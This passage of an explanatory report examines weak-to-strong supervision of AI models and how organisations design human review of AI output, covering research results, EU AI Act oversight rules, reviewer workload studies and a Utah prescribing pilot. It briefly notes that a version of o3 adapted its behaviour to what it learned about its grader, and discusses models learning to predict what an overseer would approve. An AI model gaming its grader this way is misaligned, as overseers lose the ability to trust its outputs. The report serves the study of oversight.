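*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice for training a student, because the result depends on which errors the student inherits. Suppose a supervisor's average squared error of 5 consists of 4 from one pattern of mistakes and 1 from another. A student that cannot reproduce the first pattern inherits an error of only 1, but one that cannot reproduce the second inherits 4. In an example from the paper, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

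In Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and how useful it was to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they followed a structure. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to tell which supervisor is better for a student, so the developer also needs some correct labels. Their proofs cover students that learn linearly, and all their experiments used synthetic data.

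Supervisors also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. They had a weak model trained on ordinary photographs label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, then trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the stronger model performed worse than its weak supervisor.

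Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct labels. Jeon and colleagues report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternative methods. This works when some supervisors perform better than others. If they all share a mistake, as the twelve teaching experts did, starting with the examples they agree on would teach the student that mistake first.

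In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study supervisors that rely on a misleading clue. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may partly judge the animal by its background. Liu and colleagues prove that if unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels, the student always beats its supervisor given enough labels. If not, the student can fail even with unlimited labels. Extra labels do less harm here than in Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression, where student and supervisor use the same features, because Liu and colleagues' student represents the task more simply than its supervisor does. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about improved results on several image datasets.

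The manager's labels on reports about her own city may therefore be a poor guide to how well she can supervise reports about rural evictions. Someone would have to check a sample of her labels on the rural reports.

### How accurate the labels must be

Quite inaccurate labels can still be useful, especially if the developer can avoid relying on the worst ones. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the student already knew the answer to a question. If the classifier predicted that it did, they trained the student on its own answer. Otherwise, they used the weak supervisor's label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. In the results below, the supervisor was GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the student had 14 billion parameters.

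| | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student trained on all weak labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student trained selectively | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| PGR: all labels, then selective | 46% → 65% | 4% → 15% | 21% → 35% |

The supervisor was about equally accurate on all three tasks, yet the performance gap recovered (PGR) ranged from 4% to 46% when the student trained on all the labels. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this range fits the view that a supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a student will learn. The confidence method that worked so well for Burns and colleagues backfired on the reading questions. The student scored 62.2% with it, below its supervisor.

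In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a supervisor that solved about 4% of problems on a hard mathematics test. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its answers was right, then kept the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. About 69% of the kept answers were correct. One student model scored 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training on an unfiltered sample of the supervisor's answers, 22.0% after training on the filtered answers, and 22.9% after training on correct answers.

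This does not show that supervisors can be worse than chance, since random guesses would almost never solve such problems. The filter also needed problems with known answers to train on, and it became less reliable on a different type of task. A developer also cannot read a human reviewer's activations. The reviewer's stated confidence may be a poor substitute, because the programmers who judged assertions were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

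### What the stronger model already represents

A weaker supervisor's labels can draw out knowledge only if the stronger model already has it. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the models had probably seen similar questions and answers in their training text. Future models may have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and those may be harder to draw out.

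Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older model with an accuracy of 56.6%. The better student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. Weak labels can therefore draw out an ability that a model never saw demonstrated, at least for recognising everyday objects. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. If the strong model has already narrowed down the relevant features, the number of labels it needs depends on those features rather than on the full complexity of the data.

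A model may also have the relevant knowledge but use a more prominent distinction instead. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that uses no outside labels and searches for answers that are consistent according to the model. The method did no better than chance at predicting which of two poems someone preferred when the preference was a personal one to do with the sun, since nothing directed the model to that criterion. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that all the methods it studied performed worse when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth. Combining several predictors helped only partly.

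Anthropic's attempt to use weak supervision on a production model may have failed for a similar reason. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Within five days, the agents reached a PGR of 97%, compared with 23% for the best method that two human researchers had tuned over seven days. However, the agents could submit unlimited predictions to be scored against the correct labels, which would be impossible on a task that nobody can grade.

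The team then applied one of the agents' methods, which had achieved a PGR of 78%, to Claude Sonnet 4. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be noise. It uses the stronger model's own preferences to correct weak labels, but on the production data those preferences were not clear enough to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of questioning the model would have revealed clearer preferences, but they did not test this.

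### Replacing the weak model with a person

A stronger model might learn to copy a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. That is encouraging, but there was no particular reason for the students to be good at predicting small models' errors. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which includes their misconceptions, so a future model may predict very accurately what the manager would think of a report. If developers train it on her labels, predicting what she would approve will fit those labels better than judging whether the analysis is sound.

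Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method. This is an extreme case, since the model didn't have to predict the supervisor's answers, but it shows that the method depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy. The later version of o3 that adapted to what it had learned about its grader suggests that models can learn about their supervisors and act on what they learn.

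The weak models had also trained on correct answers to the same kind of question, an advantage that many human reviewers lack. The manager, for example, has probably never been given a set of statistical analyses marked by an expert.

Burns and colleagues suggested having eight-year-olds supervise a strong model, but the closest evidence from human supervisors comes from a small experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which language models do much better than people. They were right 60% of the time on the test questions, and only 54% on the 48 examples that the researchers put in the model's prompt. Prompting with these labels did not bring out the model's full ability. However, the experiment used prompting instead of training, and labels this close to chance would give any method little information.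 A more informative test would train a model on judgements from people who know some Spanish, and then check whether it marks as correct the same fluent mistranslations that they do.

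## Setting up human review in organisations

An organisation that relies on people to check AI output has to decide who checks it, how closely they check, and what happens when they object. Laws and professional standards determine some of these choices.

### Legal and professional requirements

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has unusually specific rules on human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but with less detailed rules.

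The EU's rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as systems that mark students' work or decide who qualifies for a public benefit. Others belong to products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The rules would probably cover a system that decided who got the housing department's rent subsidy, but probably not one that wrote a report on whether the subsidy worked, so the Act would leave the department to choose the report's reviewer.

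Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

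Neither article defines the necessary competence or explicitly requires overseers to be able to do the work themselves or to catch a particular share of errors. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

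These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

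Translation has a professional standard with stricter requirements for individual reviewers. ISO 18587, published by the international standards body ISO (2017), lists the competences people need to post-edit machine translations fully, including the ability to translate and command of both languages. Schwartz's editor, who knew the subject but no French, would not qualify. Crossley explains in *ISO Blog 18587 Machine translation post editing* that translation companies can get a certificate of compliance. But the standard governs the process, so a certificate is not evidence of how many errors a company's post-editors catch.

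### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can do harm. Green examined 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Because policymakers assume they can, the policies make faulty or controversial systems appear safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

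Suppose a benefits agency is considering an AI system that wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims. The agency could not defend that error rate in public, so it buys the system and promises that a caseworker will approve every decision. If she catches a quarter of the wrongful rejections, the agency still rejects 3.75% of valid claims. Without the promise of review, it might not have bought the system.

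Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. American policy is moving in a different direction. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in government, from the White House's policy framework to new state laws.

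There are also good reasons to keep review. Reviewers in most of the experiments described earlier caught some errors, and a caseworker may know facts about a claimant that the system never received. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that people should be involved in individual decisions made by AI. It treats oversight as one of several practices that accountability requires, and calls for benefit recipients to have a say in how agencies use AI. It also acknowledges that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice. Green does not want governments simply to abandon human oversight either, and gives reasons for leaving officials some discretion.

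These positions are largely compatible. Even a reviewer who catches few errors helps if an agency adds review to thorough testing and a working appeals process. But if the agency skips the testing because it has reviewers, the public may be worse off than with a better system and no review. Green's argument is therefore strongest against organisations that have never measured what their reviewers catch.

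### How people check AI output

Most people say they check AI output, but often only when something looks wrong. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

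The most common method was to compare the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine, which 25% mentioned. Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach fails when the only errors are hard to spot. It also worked poorly for beginners in the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot.

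Some people had stopped checking because earlier answers had been right. Others said that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. One respondent, whose employer required staff to check every answer, described using another tool to check the ones that seemed suspect. A rule to check everything can easily lead to staff checking only the answers they already doubt.

Survey participants also marked which parts of sample notices they found helpful. They disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most already knew, and preferred instructions to verify the results. Several wanted to know how to do that. An employer can answer much more precisely than a chatbot's maker, for example by telling staff to compare every total with the court's records.

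These answers are self-reported, and the survey covered the general public rather than employees whose job is to review. The share who check is probably lower than reported, since checking is the more respectable answer.

### What AI does to reviewers' workload

AI can produce work faster than an organisation can find people to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company reached the goal ten months later.

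| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without commenting. On these figures, the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

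The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and fell slightly across the company. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the missing reviews might still have caught faults that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. They also describe the company as unusually favourable, because it had many new projects and no limits on spending on AI tools.

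Other evidence also points to a heavier review workload, but it is mixed on whether people review AI-written code less. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For those that did show signs of AI, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

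*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that review of AI-written code on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had become more common. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of AI agents' pull requests without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% that is normal for human-written pull requests. However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had told the agent to write them. Whether agents' work receives independent review more or less often than human work depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

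The question matters because the person who instructs the AI is its first reviewer, and may be only partially competent. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, compared 1,719 people who had submitted AI-written code to public projects. They divided the number of changes each person had ever made on GitHub by the age of the person's account, and split the group in half by the result. Pull requests from the less experienced half:

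- drew 4.5 times as many review comments
- took 5.2 times as long to resolve
- were 31% less likely to be accepted
- changed about 1.5 times as many files.

Among the 15 most heavily discussed new features from this half, typical problems were code that didn't suit the system it had to run on and code that ignored the project's conventions. One author had trouble making a feedback feature fit the project's privacy rules. An author who doesn't know such conventions cannot check for them, so the project's maintainers have to.

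The study measures activity rather than skill, so a veteran who rarely uses GitHub would count as a novice. Larger changes attract more comments, and the comparison does not adjust for size. Active developers may also work more often on projects they run themselves, where their changes are accepted more easily. The multiples are therefore poor estimates of how much extra work inexperience causes. They do suggest that an organisation can save money on the people who produce AI-assisted work but lose some of those savings on the people who review it.

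### Why a second reviewer may disappoint

Adding reviewers helps less when they have similar training, because they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. One reviewer then misses 40% of all errors.

If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, both would miss 40% × 40% = 16% of the errors. Here they both miss 1% of the easy errors (10% × 10%) but 49% of the hard ones (70% × 70%), which averages to 25%.

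| Number of reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if misses were unrelated | Errors all of them miss in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |

A second reviewer with different knowledge would help far more. If the second reviewer catches 30% of the errors the first reviewer finds easy and 90% of those the first finds hard, the two together miss 7% of each kind. The housing department would therefore do better to pair the manager with a statistician than with another housing manager, even if the statistician catches no more errors overall.

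When reviewers share blind spots, a common way of estimating how many errors remain also gives too low a number. In the example with similar training, two reviewers check work that contains 100 errors. Each finds 60, and 45 of those are found by both. The second reviewer has therefore found three-quarters of the first one's errors. The method assumes that the second reviewer found the same share of all the errors, so the 60 would be three-quarters of a total of 80. Together the reviewers have found 75, so they conclude that 5 remain, when there are actually 25.

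More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will flag 19%. People may also read less carefully when they know a colleague will read the same work, in which case a second reviewer adds even less than the table shows.

### Comparing review designs

Suppose an organisation handles 1,000 outputs a month, of which 50 are wrong. A partially competent reviewer spends 5 minutes on each output, catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones. An expert needs 30 minutes per output and catches 90% of the wrong ones.

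| Design | Monthly cost | Wrong outputs caught | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves or rejects everything | 83 reviewer hours | 30 | She also rejects 95 correct outputs |
| The reviewer refers what she doubts to the expert | 83 reviewer hours, 63 expert hours | 27 | The expert never sees the 20 errors she accepted |
| The expert judges every case before seeing the AI's answer | 500 expert hours | 45 | It saves little or no time |
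| The expert audits a random 10% | 50 expert hours | 4 or 5 | Most errors get through |
| Someone plants errors to test the reviewer | Time to make and remove them | None directly | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Software tests every output | Time to write the tests | All errors of the kinds the tests cover | People trust outputs that passed the wrong tests |

Most oversight rules suggest a design in which a person approves every output. This can work when errors are obvious and volume is low. When volume doubles, as it did for the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues, the easiest thing to cut is the time spent on each output, and approval records look the same whether or not reviewers cut it.

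Referral to an expert makes much better use of the expert's time than a full expert review. In the example, it takes an eighth of the hours and catches more than half as many errors. But it depends on the reviewer doubting the right cases, and the programmers who judged assertions were about as confident when wrong as when right. A fixed rule is safer where the reviewer's blind spots are known. For example, the manager could send every statistical model to the statistician, even when she sees nothing wrong with it.

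Evidence from radiology suggests that recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output protects reviewers from being led by it. A reviewer who could not do the work alone has no such judgement to record, but she can still write down what she expects before she opens the report, such as roughly how many evictions there were and which districts had the most. For routine cases where experts do no better with AI than the AI does alone, an organisation might instead assign each case to either an expert or the AI.

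Random audits catch few errors, so their main use is to measure the error rate among the outputs that reviewers accepted. Small audits give only a rough estimate. If an expert checks 100 accepted outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 outputs with no errors found. These limits assume that the expert misses nothing.

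An organisation can directly measure a reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors they catch, by planting errors in the work they review. Audits can also measure it, but only slowly when errors are rare. Airports test their staff this way by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The planted errors should resemble those the AI system really makes. They should also carry the same label as its other work, because teachers responded differently to harsh marks when these were labelled as an AI's. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure that none reaches a customer. People flag more when errors are more common, so planting errors may also improve review, but the measured hit rate will then be too high for periods without planted errors.

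Automatic tests are the easiest way to catch an error that somebody has already thought of. A program can check every time that the figures in a report add up, which leaves the reviewer free to look for one kind of fault that the program can't detect. In the code review experiments, telling developers to concentrate on security had a large effect. A second AI system that reads the output may share the first one's mistakes, so organisations need to measure its hit rate before it replaces a person.

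Most organisations will need to combine several kinds of review. For the manager's reports, a sensible combination would have software check the arithmetic, the manager check the housing facts and the purpose, a statistician check every model, and someone who had no part in the work carry out a yearly audit.

### Staged oversight in Utah

A pilot in Utah relaxes human review in stages as evidence accumulates. Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages:

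1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A physician then checks a sample every week.

The reviewers can prescribe acne treatments themselves, so they are fully competent to oversee the system. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a missed error. Few organisations narrow the AI's task this much before deciding how to review it, though doing so may protect people more than the review does.

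Requiring approval before AI output is used can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. Later review can only shorten the harm, and checking a weekly sample mostly shows whether the system's overall performance is getting worse.

The first stage can detect common errors but not rare ones. If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3% if they would catch every error, or about 5% if they would catch only 60%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of occurring among the first 500. This schedule may be acceptable for a mild skin treatment, but it would be far too short for a drug that can kill.

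An organisation that copies this design should decide beforehand what findings would delay the next stage, since reaching 100 patients does not justify moving on if there were several errors among them. It should also return to the first stage when the supplier changes the model, because a new version can make different errors. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, which would help show whether a low rate of rejected prescriptions means that the AI is good or that physicians are just accepting its choices.

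### Does a short course help?

Training is the cheapest help an employer can give reviewers, and EU law now requires less of it. The AI Act originally obliged organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the amended law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

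The evidence that brief general training improves review is weak. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave high school students mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this over-reliance, and those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

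The text therefore seems to have raised the false alarm rate without raising the hit rate. A general warning makes people more suspicious but doesn't help them tell wrong answers from right ones. The study tested one short text on students solving puzzles, so longer or more specific training may still work. England's radiographers read mammograms about as well as radiologists, but only after long training in that one task. The manager's training would probably work better if she searched past reports for known errors before seeing the answers.

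### Questions to answer before assigning a reviewer

1. Which parts of the output can this person judge, and against what records, rules or examples?
2. Who judges the remaining parts, and does that person see all of them or only the ones that the first reviewer doubts?
3. When someone last tested the reviewer on known errors, what share did she catch, and how many correct outputs did she reject?
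4. Can she see the source text, data or code, or only the AI system's account of it?
5. How many minutes does she have for each output, and what gives way if the volume doubles?
6. What can she do when she has a doubt but cannot name the fault, and does her employer penalise the delay?
7. Who checks a sample of the outputs she approved, and how large must the sample be to reveal an unacceptable error rate?
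8. How much harm can a missed error do, and can anyone reverse it?
9. What happens to the review when the supplier changes the model?
10. Would the organisation use the system if nobody reviewed its output? If not, what evidence does it have that the review catches enough?
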